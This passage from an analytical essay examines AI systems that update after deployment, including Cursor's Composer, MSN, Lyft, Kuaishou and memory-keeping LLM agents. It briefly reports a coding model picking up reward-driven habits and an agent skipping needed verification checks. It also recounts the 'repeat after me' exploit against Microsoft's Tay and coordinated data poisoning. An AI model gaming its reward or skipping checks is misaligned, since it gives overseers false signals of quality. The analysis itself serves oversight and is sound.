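That is a fair description of the whole operation, including Cursor's training computers, but Composer itself is retrained on a very short release cycle. Each version keeps the same weights while it serves users, and Cursor tests its successor before release. A programmer who corrects Composer at ten o'clock will be using the same weights at eleven, unless a new version has arrived. If the next version does better, it is because Cursor trained it on a large batch of reactions from many people.

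Tab is closer to the border. Its weights also stay fixed between updates, but Jain describes no test between updating the weights and sending them to users. If Cursor runs none, users are the first to try each version. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the Tab cycle in which users do try each version first. The system updates the model on users' reactions and gives it back to them, and only then runs an A/B test to decide whether to deploy it more widely. The test measures the acceptance rate, which the model was already trained to raise.

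Freezing each version is still useful even when a new one comes out every five hours. Cursor can stop a bad version before anyone uses it, and test results for one copy apply to all of them. If a customer reports a serious error, engineers can find the exact weights that produced it and run them again.

Other benefits of retraining at base mostly disappear. Analysts who retrain a mine detector can look at the new images first, but nobody can read billions of tokens in five hours. Slow-acting faults are also harder to undo. A five-hour cycle produces about 34 versions a week and 144 a month. If someone finds a security hole a month after the assistant wrote it, later versions may still make the same mistake, because each is trained from the previous version's weights. Cursor could restore a version from before the fault, but it would lose a month of other corrections.

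### Approval by automatic tests

Comparing each version only with its predecessor can hide a slow decline, as it can with updates to medical devices. At Composer's rate of updates, a loss of a tenth of a percentage point per version would add up to about 14 points in a month.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, propose a stricter gate, called SIFT, for software that sorts business documents. All four researchers work for FlowX.AI, which sells the software. A small model classifies most pages and passes the uncertain ones to a large language model, whose answers become training data for the small one. The system retrains the small model when enough new data has arrived, when the model reaches a certain age, or when its confidence has drifted.

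Each new candidate must pass two checks. The customer names the critical classes, such as non-disclosure agreements, and the candidate must not score below the current model on any of them. The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged pages that belong to the class with the share of the class's pages that the model finds. The candidate must also do at least as well as the current model on a fixed set of examples that the developer never uses for training. A drop in either check blocks the release. If the candidate passes and meets any required improvement in accuracy, it can replace the current model automatically; otherwise it waits for a person.

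Răduță and colleagues tested part of this design on news articles in four categories, with "Business" as the critical class. They deliberately started with a weak model.

| Candidate | Accuracy on 1,000 fixed examples | F1 for Business | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.1% | 0.609 | Already in use |
| Retrained on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8% | 0.694 | Released |
| Retrained on answers from GPT-5.4-mini | 71.8% | 0.693 | Released |
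| Retrained after 60% of Business labels were made wrong | Not reported | 0.345 | Blocked |

The gate made the right decision each time, but these were easy cases. Almost any test would catch a fall from 0.609 to 0.345. The experiment included no slightly worse candidate, no change in the incoming documents over time, and no human review. Răduță and colleagues also acknowledge that the fixed set cannot reveal errors on new kinds of documents it doesn't contain, and that the language model and the fixed set could share a blind spot. If a customer names no critical classes, the first check lets every successfully trained candidate through.

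Blocking any drop prevents slow decline on the fixed set, because the score can never fall from one release to the next. But chance then matters more. Suppose a candidate and the current model are equally good and, out of 1,000 examples, each gets an average of 50 right that the other gets wrong. The candidate will score lower almost half the time, and a person will have to review it. This will happen more often if there are several critical classes.

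A candidate that is truly one point worse would still pass about one time in six. If it passes because of a lucky score, that score becomes the standard for the next candidate. Over many releases, the standard can rise above what the models really achieve, so good candidates fail and the review queue grows.

SIFT's example is a monthly retraining, so such a queue is manageable. At Composer's pace, if half the candidates failed by chance, someone would have to review 72 a month. Cursor could allow a small margin for chance, but it would have to measure that margin from a version several weeks old, because the slow decline could return if it used the latest one.

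A fixed set of test tasks is also harder to build for a coding agent, because a request can have many good solutions and users' requests keep changing. Cursor regularly replaces CursorBench with harder editions, which keeps the tasks relevant but means that scores from different editions can't be compared directly. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on an earlier edition, and Cursor reports 48.6% for the later Grok 4.7 on edition 4.1, but the newer model is probably not worse at coding. To measure progress, Cursor would need to run old and new models on the same edition, and preferably keep some tasks unchanged for years.

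### What a person can still review

Reading sessions would not be enough to approve each version. Four reviewers who spend ten minutes on each session could read 120 in five hours, and by then the next version would be ready. If they found no sign of a certain fault, it could still affect up to about 2.5% of sessions, at 95% confidence.

People can review the parts of the process that change more slowly, including what the reward counts, which examples the software discards, what the tests cover, and how large a loss the gate allows. Cursor corrected both of Composer's faults by changing how it calculated the reward. Checking what score a broken call or a question would receive might have revealed those faults before training began.

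Staff can also watch trends across many versions, as they did with the share of responses containing edits. During the main training of Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to discourage such habits. To find an unexpected habit, someone has to look at the model's work without knowing in advance what to count.

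A practical arrangement would combine fast updates with a slower human review. Once a week, testers could work with the current version, compare it with one from a month earlier, and approve it as a reference. The system could then release further versions automatically, as long as tests showed that they stayed within set limits of that reference. If the testers objected, updates would pause and users would return to the last approved version. The limits would work like a medical device's change plan, but people would renew them every week. Some faults would still reach users for a few days, which seems acceptable for a tool whose output programmers can inspect, but much less so for an agent that can deploy code by itself.

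### After the sale to SpaceX

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, for $60 billion according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) promised customers stronger and cheaper models but did not mention real-time learning.

The companies had already begun to train models together. Grok 4.5, which came out in July, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and agents. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 followed as named releases. By early November, the menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok but no longer Composer. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November but kept the software that runs its agents. By then SpaceX had merged the two companies' product and machine-learning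 teams, according to ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026).

Users' sessions therefore still provide training data, but the company now promotes larger, less frequent releases. It may also be updating Tab or the Grok models between named releases. The company does not say in these announcements whether the five-hour cycle continues.

Longer tasks would make such a cycle harder to maintain. When Jackson and colleagues described it, users typically responded within an hour of an edit, but the researchers expected future agents to work for several hours before asking for input. Grok 4.7's training already concentrates on problems that take many hours. If an agent works on a task for six hours, a five-hour cycle will replace the version that started it before the user can judge the result.

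## News, ride-hailing and chat systems that learn in service

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before users get it, even when the next version is only five hours away. Some other systems update their parameters as clicks, fares or purchases come in, and use the new parameters immediately without such a test. Microsoft chose news stories for MSN this way in 2016, Lyft adopted the method in 2021 to match drivers with riders, and many large recommendation systems work this way today.

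### Choosing headlines on MSN

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe Microsoft's Decision Service. On MSN's homepage, it chose the article for the most prominent slot. Editors first selected a few dozen articles. For each visit, a simple linear model then picked the one the reader seemed most likely to click, based on the articles' topics and MSN's data about the reader, such as location, age and the subjects of earlier clicks.

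Clicks, like reactions to Tab's suggestions, provide information only about what was shown. A click on a politics story doesn't show whether the same reader would have clicked on a sports story. A system that always displayed the article it rated highest might never find a better choice. The Decision Service therefore picked an article at random 33% of the time and logged the probability of each choice.

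Suppose there are ten articles, and the model ranks a politics story first for a certain group of readers. The system shows that story on 67% of their visits and picks at random from all ten articles on the other 33%, so the politics story appears on 70.3% of visits and each of the others on 3.3%. Over 10,000 visits, the politics story gets 352 clicks from 7,030 showings, and a sports story gets 33 clicks from 330. The learner divides each story's clicks by the logged probability of showing it. This gives about 500 for politics (352 / 0.703) and 1,000 for sports (33 / 0.033), which are the clicks each story would probably have drawn if it had been shown on every visit. The model should switch to sports, although politics received about ten times as many actual clicks.

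The same calculation can estimate the average reward of any rule π for choosing articles, including one that MSN has never used:

(1/N) · Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} · rₜ / pₜ

Here xₜ is the information available on visit t, aₜ the article shown, rₜ the reward (1 for a click, 0 for none) and pₜ the logged probability. The term 1{…} equals 1 when π would have chosen the article shown, and 0 otherwise.

The system waited ten minutes for a click before passing each visit to the learner. Without a fixed wait, articles that attract quick clicks, such as clickbait, would have gained a temporary advantage. The learner adjusted its weights as visits came in, and MSN's servers received the updated weights every five minutes. In a two-week A/B test against the editors' ordering, the click rate rose by more than 25% in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another with ten times the traffic.

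### What freezing would have cost MSN

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a model on one day's data and tested it, unchanged, on the next two days. Compared with a model trained on the same day's data, it achieved 73% of the click rate on day 2 and 46% on day 3.

This drift was very fast, presumably because most of the stories had changed and readers had moved on to other news. By day 3, the frozen model may even have been worse than using no model. In a separate test on a full day of data, the learner finished 42% ahead of the editors' ordering. If each day's own model had the same lead, the frozen one would have been about 4% better than the editors on day 2 (1.42 × 0.73) and 35% worse on day 3 (1.42 × 0.46). This estimate is rough because it combines two tests.

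The comparison somewhat favours learning in service, because day 2's model had already trained on day 2's readers, whereas a live system starts the day without that data. This disadvantage would not last long. In the full-day test, the learner overtook the editors after about 65,000 visits, which would take roughly a minute at 1,000 requests a second.

A more important limitation is that the test compared a same-day model only with one that was a day or two old. Retraining every hour, with an automatic test before each release, might have recovered much of the loss. The figures show that daily releases are too slow for a news page, but not that Microsoft had to release updates without testing them first.

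### Matching drivers and riders at Lyft

Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting ride requests and available drivers, scores each possible pair, and finds the set of matches with the highest total score. Sending the nearest driver to each rider in turn can increase the total pickup time. Suppose driver A is three minutes from rider 1 and ten from rider 2, while driver B is two minutes from rider 1 and five from rider 2. If B goes to rider 1, A has to go to rider 2, and the pickups take 12 minutes in total. If A goes to rider 1 and B to rider 2, they take eight.

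Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how Lyft changed the scores to take account of what happens after a trip. The system estimates V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. A trip then scores well if it pays well or leaves the driver somewhere valuable. After each match, the system corrects its estimate:

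V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the driver's situation at the destination, and d is the length of the trip. The discount factor γ gives later earnings slightly less weight, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose V is $225 in Oakland and $200 in part of San Francisco, and a driver takes a $45 trip from Oakland to that part of San Francisco. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20 more than predicted. With α = 0.01, the value for Oakland rises to $225.20. When a driver waits without a fare, the value for that area falls slightly. The next round of matching, seconds later, uses the new values.

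Lyft builds V from separate values for factors such as zone, time and type of vehicle. A neural network could have captured more detail, but Azagirre and colleagues judged one not transparent enough for such a critical system. The factor values are the model's parameters, and they change while the model is in use. Earlier ride-hailing systems trained on past trips and then kept their values fixed for a long period, such as a week. In Miami, Lyft's values rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and were close to that level again in the last two days of the week.

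### How Lyft tested it

Lyft could not use an ordinary A/B test, because both groups of riders would have shared the same drivers. If the new method moved drivers to busier areas, riders in the comparison group would have benefited too.

Lyft instead ran switchback experiments, in which a whole region alternates between the old and new methods. In a simplified version, a random draw assigns one method to the first hour and the other to the second. The following week reverses the assignments, so both methods run on Monday mornings and Saturday nights. Analysts discard data from around each switch. In practice, most measures took two or three hours to settle after the new method started, because drivers move only when riders want to go somewhere. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours, which made the experiment longer.

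In the 2021 tests, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13% with the new method. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it introduced the method in all its markets.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of learning after deployment, although Behdin and colleagues present the results as evidence for it. The old method did not use the new driver values at all, so the gain comes from looking ahead as well as from updating the values in service. A fairer test would have included a third option that used last week's values without updating them. The Miami figures suggest that live values would perform better on unusual days, but the difference might be small on ordinary days.

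### Recommenders that update continuously today

*CS3* (2026) describes online learning as widely adopted in industrial recommendation systems and sets out the usual sequence. The system shows an item and waits for the user's response. The developer's computers then train on that response and periodically copy the updated parameters to the machines that serve users.

*TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selects advertisements for live shopping broadcasts on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The system has more than 400 million daily users. Every minute, it recalculates the code that identifies each active advertisement, because a broadcast's products and prices can change within minutes. The model also trains continually on small batches of user activity. In an experiment lasting several weeks on 10% of traffic, advertising revenue was 16.1% higher than with the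 existing system. As at Lyft, the new system differed from the old one in several ways, so the figure does not measure the benefit of continuous updating alone.

In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model's parameters to the machines that serve it takes more than 26 minutes over a 100-gigabit network. They propose training small corrections on the serving machines, whose processors are mostly idle. In their tests, this improved accuracy by 0.04–0.24% over methods that send changes across the network.

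Their design is the closest of these to a survey boat that adjusts its own weights at sea. It also brings back the problem of copies that learn different things. Yu and colleagues say a production system must give the same output for the same input on every machine, so machines that learn from their own traffic need some way to stay consistent.

### The argument that deployed systems should never stop learning

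Behdin and colleagues use the term "train-then-fix" for the usual practice of freezing a system and retraining it once its performance has declined. Performance therefore falls gradually and recovers sharply with each retraining. They argue that many systems should instead keep learning if they still receive a reward signal after deployment and the world is too complex for them to find an ideal rule with the capacity and time they have. They call this situation "measurable deployment".

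They give four reasons why conditions change after deployment:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. A recommender can alter people's tastes, and Lyft moves a driver with every match.
- Outside conditions change with the seasons, the market, new regulations or wear in a machine.
- People change the goal, for example when a company adopts a new safety rule.
- Situations arise that no finite period of training could have covered.

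The argument relies on a definition from earlier research, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best possible agents for it never stop learning. A system that can't reach an ideal rule but still gets feedback on its performance gives up possible improvements if it settles on any fixed rule. Behdin and colleagues accept that some systems can stop learning. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so a program that plays it perfectly can't improve. Learning can also stop when a system receives no reward signal, because it has no feedback to use.

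Their own experiment uses a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing upright while rust builds up in the hinge. A program that keeps learning continues to do well as friction increases, while copies of it frozen at various points fail. Without rust, the copies frozen later do just as well as the learner. The experiment illustrates the argument clearly, but under favourable conditions, because the simulation supplies an exact reward at every step and a pendulum that falls can be swung up again.

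Behdin and colleagues also concede that regular retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, which limits updates to what those people know. This makes the disagreement narrower than the term "train-then-fix" suggests. A frozen model that nobody updates is easy to beat, but the stronger alternative is a model that its developer retrains often and tests before each release. That comparison depends on how much performance is lost while waiting for the test and how much harm the test prevents.

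### Whether the reward measures what matters

The argument holds only if a higher reward means a better system. Microsoft partly checked this. While clicks on MSN rose, visits per user and average visit length held steady or improved, so readers were probably not clicking on headlines that put them off the site. But these figures, like clicks, measure use of the site, and a page could score well on all of them while leaving its readers poorly informed.

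A system's reward is harder to interpret because the system also affects its users. If a recommender gradually gives people a taste for stories that are easy to recommend, its click rate will rise even if its choices are no better by their original standards. Behdin and colleagues treat such changes as a reason to keep learning, but the changes are equally a reason to distrust the reward, because the system helps produce the preferences it then learns to satisfy.

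A completed ride is better evidence, since the passenger wanted to go somewhere and got there, but the fare doesn't cover everything that matters about a ride. Suppose two riders at the same pickup point each offer a $20 trip, one to an area where V is $10 higher and the other to an area where it is $20 lower. Ignoring the discount and cancellations, the first trip scores $30 and the second scores $0. When drivers are scarce, the rider going to the quieter area may wait longer. Lyft's published averages show that riders did better overall, but they don't break down the results by destination.

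In training, Kuaishou gives more weight to examples that led to a purchase or a shopping-cart click than to those that led only to a brief visit. It also gives more weight to users and advertisements that bring in more money. This matches the company's interests more closely than counting clicks would, but a purchase doesn't show whether the buyer was still pleased with it a week later.

A mistaken reward can harm a retrained system too, as OpenAI found with thumbs-up ratings, but retraining gives people a chance to notice the problem before they release the next version. An online learner starts acting on a bad reward within minutes, and its dashboard figures may improve meanwhile.

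### Errors that are costly or permanent

A learning system gets little evidence about alternatives unless it varies its actions. MSN could show random articles on a third of visits because its editors had already approved every article in the selection, so the worst likely result was that readers saw a dull headline. A hospital could not silence a third of its sepsis alerts at random for the same purpose.

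The delay in feedback also matters. MSN's learner received the first results from a new model ten minutes after the model started choosing headlines. At 1,000 requests a second, a faulty model would have chosen 600,000 headlines before any results arrived. A news page would lose some clicks, but the same delay would be far too long in a system where each error injures someone.

Behdin and colleagues address permanent failures mainly as a problem of measurement. Researchers often judge a continual learner by its average reward over a long period, which makes sense only if the system can recover from its mistakes. They recommend measuring performance on the situations the system actually encounters. That would make comparisons between learners more informative, but it would not prevent irreversible mistakes.

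They answer the objection that a tested, fixed system is safer by arguing that fixed systems also become unsafe as conditions change, or else need people to intervene, which has its own risks. They also cite a large body of research on learning safely, including work on agents that act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Fixed systems do become unsafe as conditions change, as the sepsis model in Michigan showed. But the intervention they count as a risk includes the release test, which also stops bad updates from reaching patients.

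The argument is therefore convincing for news, advertisements and ride matching, where feedback arrives quickly and each mistake is small, but much weaker for medical alarms. It hardly applies to weapons that learn after deployment, because they seldom receive prompt and reliable information about whom they hit. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to signals that people can trust. Azagirre and colleagues, who favour wider use of online reinforcement learning, wrote in 2023 that people mostly used it for games, simulations and fairly low-risk tasks.

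### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

An online learner that follows the latest data gradually loses what it learned from older data. In Lyft's update rule, each correction keeps a fraction 1 − α of the previous estimate. With α = 0.01, about 5% of the original estimate remains after 300 updates (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Forgetting is useful when demand shifts permanently, but it also erases what the system learned from rare events. Unless Lyft stores data from New Year's Eve separately, the system will have to learn that night's pattern again the following year.

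Forgetting is harder to control in neural networks, where old and new cases share parameters. Ye and colleagues write that continuous reinforcement learning can destabilise a model by repeatedly disturbing what it has learned from users' recorded behaviour. Kuaishou alternates short bursts of reinforcement learning with longer periods of ordinary training on that behaviour. Adding the bursts raised the revenue gain from 13.5% to 16.1%, but this comparison does not measure how much forgetting the periods between them prevented.

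Another difficulty is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time on changing data becomes less able to learn anything new. One possible cause involves a common type of hidden unit that outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training pushes that sum below zero for every input, small changes to the unit's weights no longer affect the network's output, so training stops updating them and the unit stays inactive. A developer who retrains a model offline can start again from random weights, but an online learner can do so only if a second copy trains in the background while the first continues to serve users.

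Simpler models can also become slow to adapt, because many online methods reduce their learning rate over time, so each new example counts for less. MSN's system reset the rate every day to prevent this, while another customer of the Decision Service kept it constant.

Behdin and colleagues reply that forgetting and loss of plasticity are weaknesses of particular algorithms, and that the problem still calls for continual learning. That is true by their definition, but developers have to choose among existing algorithms. The paper also cites research in which two of the most widely used methods for setting update sizes proved unsuitable for a simple continual task.

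### Corrupted data, and what is known about Tay

When users supply the training signal, a coordinated group can try to distort it with false clicks, ratings or messages. If no analyst inspects the data first, an online learner needs automatic defences, such as limits on how much any one account or example can affect the model. Ye and colleagues limit the weight of each training example, though for general robustness, not specifically to prevent attacks.

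People often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, as an example of this danger. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse the chatbot's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

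Users could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016). Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president quoted in the article, admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". This was Tay's best-documented fault, and it did not involve learning, so a chatbot with frozen parameters could have had the same fault.

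In the common account, Tay also learned from its conversations. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, written for a course, says that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Microsoft encouraged this belief by saying on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek also reports that Tay moved from repeating messages to generating offensive ones of its own.

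Those messages could have come from updated parameters, stored records of earlier conversations, the text of the current conversation or the original training data. The website's promise of a more personal experience would fit stored records just as well as updated parameters. None of these accounts includes evidence that would settle the question, such as a comparison of the parameters before and after. Tay shows that people will quickly attack a public chatbot, but it is weak evidence about what happens when they corrupt an online learner's training data.

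### Keeping an online learner within limits

Tests of an online learner go out of date as its parameters change. Lyft's 2021 experiment evaluated a method of updating driver values under that year's conditions, not a particular set of values, so its results don't guarantee that the values a year later will be as good. Behdin and colleagues accept this and recommend that testing continue for as long as the system learns. They suggest watching for falling performance, changes in the incoming data and breaches of safety limits, with a fallback ready to take over. They also advise developers to practise on artificial changes before deployment, such as altered rewards or distorted inputs.

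The Decision Service could do some of this from its logs, using the formula for average reward to estimate in real time how the current model compared with alternatives such as the editors' ordering. Agarwal and colleagues proposed using these estimates to trigger an alert or a rollback, though their customers had not yet put such alerts into production. An old copy of MSN's model would have been a poor fallback because it lost more than half its relative performance in two days, whereas editors update their ordering as the news changes.

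Systems that learn in service also need good records. The Decision Service gave every model an identification number, logged which model made each choice, and recorded the order in which the learner processed events. Engineers could therefore reproduce a model's training exactly, which helped them trace several faults even though a new model went out every five minutes. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This is unnecessary, as the Decision Service shows, and would make a serious error much harder to investigate.

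The most dependable limits restrict what the system can do, whatever its parameters are. At Lyft, the learned values affect the scores, but a fixed rule ensures that no driver gets two separate riders at once, and filters exclude some driver-rider pairs. At MSN, the learner could choose only from articles that editors had selected, and editors could lock a breaking story in place. If the learning went wrong, these systems could make poor choices, but only among options that people had already accepted. A medical alarm is harder to limit this way because it can only sound or stay silent, and either can be wrong for a particular patient.

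## Agents that keep notes while their parameters stay fixed

The news and ride-hailing systems improved after deployment because their parameters changed. An agent built on a large language model can improve while its parameters stay fixed, because the program around the model saves text about what happened and includes it in the model's later input.

### How stored text changes a frozen model's answers

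A language model uses its parameters θ and its context C to calculate a probability for each possible next word. The context is the text the model receives, such as instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the program has added. Changing C changes the probabilities, even though θ stays the same. If the context includes three invoices and the codes that clerks gave them, the model will often code a fourth invoice in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning.

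The effect normally ends with the conversation, because the next one starts with a fresh context. To carry something over, the program saves text in a memory store, such as a file or a database. The context has limited room, so many systems search the store and retrieve only the entries that seem relevant.

Suppose a bank employee uses such an agent to help a customer who has lost a debit card five days before a trip. The agent orders a standard replacement, which takes a week. The employee tells it that the card should have gone by express delivery, with the reason code "travel". After the conversation, the program gives the model the transcript and the correction and prompts it to write a rule. The model writes: "WHEN a customer has lost a card and mentions a trip within seven days, THEN order a replacement with express delivery and reason code travel." Software checks that the rule contains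 the exact values from the correction and stores it under the search phrase "lost card before a trip".

A week later, another customer loses a card before a holiday. The model searches the store, which brings the rule into its context, and orders express delivery. If someone deleted the rule, the model would probably order the standard card again.

### Learning from feedback at a simulated bank

The customer is hypothetical, but the steps come from *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026). All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

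They used the banking part of τ-bench, a set of tests in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules. Another model, GPT-5.2, plays the customer. The agent passes if the final state of the database is correct.

The agents ran on Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, and Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger commercial model. Without memory, an agent could only search the policy documents. With "verdict" feedback, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could store only a warning about what to avoid. With "correction" feedback, it also received the right sequence of actions after each failure. To save money, the researchers tested "verdict" feedback only on Mistral Large.

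Each condition covered 97 tasks with four trials each, or 388 conversations. The store started empty, and the agent attempted every task once before repeating any. In a second experiment, each model read the store that the other had built from corrections, but could not add to it.

| Model | Source of notes | Trials passed | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
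| Mistral Large | Own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's store | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's store | 31.4% | 46 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first trial and 23 on the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 26 to 48. Without memory, results stayed flat, so the improvement came from the notes.

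Both models failed the same seventeen tasks in all seven runs, a total of 28 attempts per task. In the correction runs, the models received the right actions for these tasks after every failure, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier results in which the best models solved only about 40% of the tasks even with the essential documents in their context. Some of these seventeen tasks are evidently hard to carry out even when the agent has the rules.

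Notes may also have done some harm. With corrections, Mistral Large failed every attempt at 3 of the 13 tasks it had solved without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed every attempt at 6 of the 40 it had solved. Without memory, the models had solved most of these tasks only once in four trials, so chance could explain many of the losses.

One objection is that the store works as an answer key, because the agent attempts the same 97 tasks four times. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognise the situation, and that each model benefited from the other's notes. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because both models faced the same tasks and an answer key would help either one.

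The first-trial results support the objection. By the time the agent first attempted the later tasks, the store already held notes on most of the earlier ones. Yet with corrections the models solved 9 and 26 tasks on the first trial, against 6 and 22 without memory, which Tablan and colleagues treat as roughly equal. The notes helped when a situation recurred but did little for new ones. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task mostly depends on its own rule. Real customers bring the same problems repeatedly, so the gain could still be valuable to a bank, although real corrections will sometimes be wrong, unlike those in the experiment.

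### Notes and parameter updates on the same tasks

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience also helps with new tasks. They scored the agent on each task before it had any experience of that task, so only earlier, different tasks could help. The 109 tasks came from four settings: a code repository, a set of office-style apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. Tasks within each setting shared a structure.

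The agent used a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and succeeded in 28.8% of attempts without adaptation. Reinforcement learning that updated a small set of added weights after each round raised this to 37.0%. Putting records of earlier successful attempts in the context, with the weights unchanged, gave 49.4%. Combining the two methods gave 51.6%, but this last gain is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

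Stored experience can help with an unfamiliar task when the task shares a setting with earlier ones. In the apps, for example, the agent almost stopped looking up documentation because the earlier records showed how to use the same functions.

On the database tasks, the agent also increasingly skipped a check it still needed, submitting an answer without first running a query to verify it. Wrong submissions became more common, and the best way of using stored records raised success only from 28.5% to 32.7%. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can improve how an agent uses its records because it rewards successful attempts, which often include checks.

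A broader comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), tested eight methods on another small model, Qwen3-8B. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions. It brought a large gain on financial questions, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the method adapted the instructions to biology. It was also the best method at picking up facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia, but accuracy on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1.

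Updating the parameters was not reliably safer. One form of retraining cut accuracy on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, while another kept it above the starting level on average. The paper concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of its settings and that some changes call for "actual learning". That conclusion is limited to small models and is hard to reconcile with Mirtaheri and colleagues' results, in which context gave the larger gain. The results probably differ because Mirtaheri and colleagues kept full records of attempts, while this paper's methods compressed experience into general instructions.

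### When rewritten notes make an agent worse

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined this compression. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated a set of general lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

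The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage. Each rewrite can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. The bank's rule about lost cards might shrink to "WHEN a customer has lost a card, THEN use express delivery", and the agent would pay for express delivery to customers who were not travelling.

On a longer series of puzzles, an agent that rewrote its lessons in place reached 43.2% accuracy. One that could add and delete lessons but not edit them reached 64.0%, and one that kept the original records without summarising them reached 76.6%. More capable models had the same problem later in the series. A coding agent running on GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With full control over its notes, it peaked at 80% and had fallen to 68% by step 400.

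*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these failures, the agent had followed a particular stored item, which was usually wrong. Linking each note to the evidence behind it lowered the rate of regressions from 6.5% to 4.5%.

### What the release test no longer covers

A developer tests an agent whose store of notes is empty or has known contents. After several weeks of use, customers have an agent with the same parameters but a store that nobody has tested. The version number will not have changed if it covers only the parameters. The British defence ministry defines software to include all relevant data, which would make the store part of the release.

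Each customer soon has a different store of notes, so many combinations of model and notes are untested. Replacing the model creates more, because the notes remain. Tablan and colleagues' results are encouraging, because both models improved when they read notes the other had written. But they also cite earlier work in which transferring notes between models made results worse than having no memory.

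Freezing the parameters is still useful, because emptying the store restores the tested system exactly. People can also read and edit the notes because they are text, whereas nobody can read 744 sonar weights that way, let alone the billions in a language model. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) lists these among the advantages of external memory, along with the ability to move it from one agent to another.

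### Ways to control the notes

A developer can release the store in numbered versions. The agent reads a fixed version while new notes collect in a separate copy, which goes into service only after approval. Tablan and colleagues' second experiment suggests that this can work, since both models benefited from stores that they could not change. However, waiting for approval delays corrections. If the bank approves notes every Friday, the agent cannot use a correction made on Monday until the end of the week. Saved versions also allow a rollback, which might have restored the GPT-5.5 agent's notes to the state in which it scored 80%.

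Someone can also review new entries before the agent uses them. When Zhang and colleagues removed one faulty procedure from a shopping agent's memory, the agent's success rate rose. The procedure had made the agent keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. But a reviewer has to notice when a plausible rule lacks a condition, and the work grows with the number of entries. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that large collections of written notes can become outdated or contradictory and are hard to audit.

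Automatic checks take less work but catch fewer errors. The software at the simulated bank rejected rules that left out a value from the correction, but it could not detect whether the "WHEN" part was too broad. Reviewing entries one at a time, whoever does it, also cannot prevent every failure. If 52% of memory-related failures come from following a particular item, removing every bad item would still leave nearly half of those failures.

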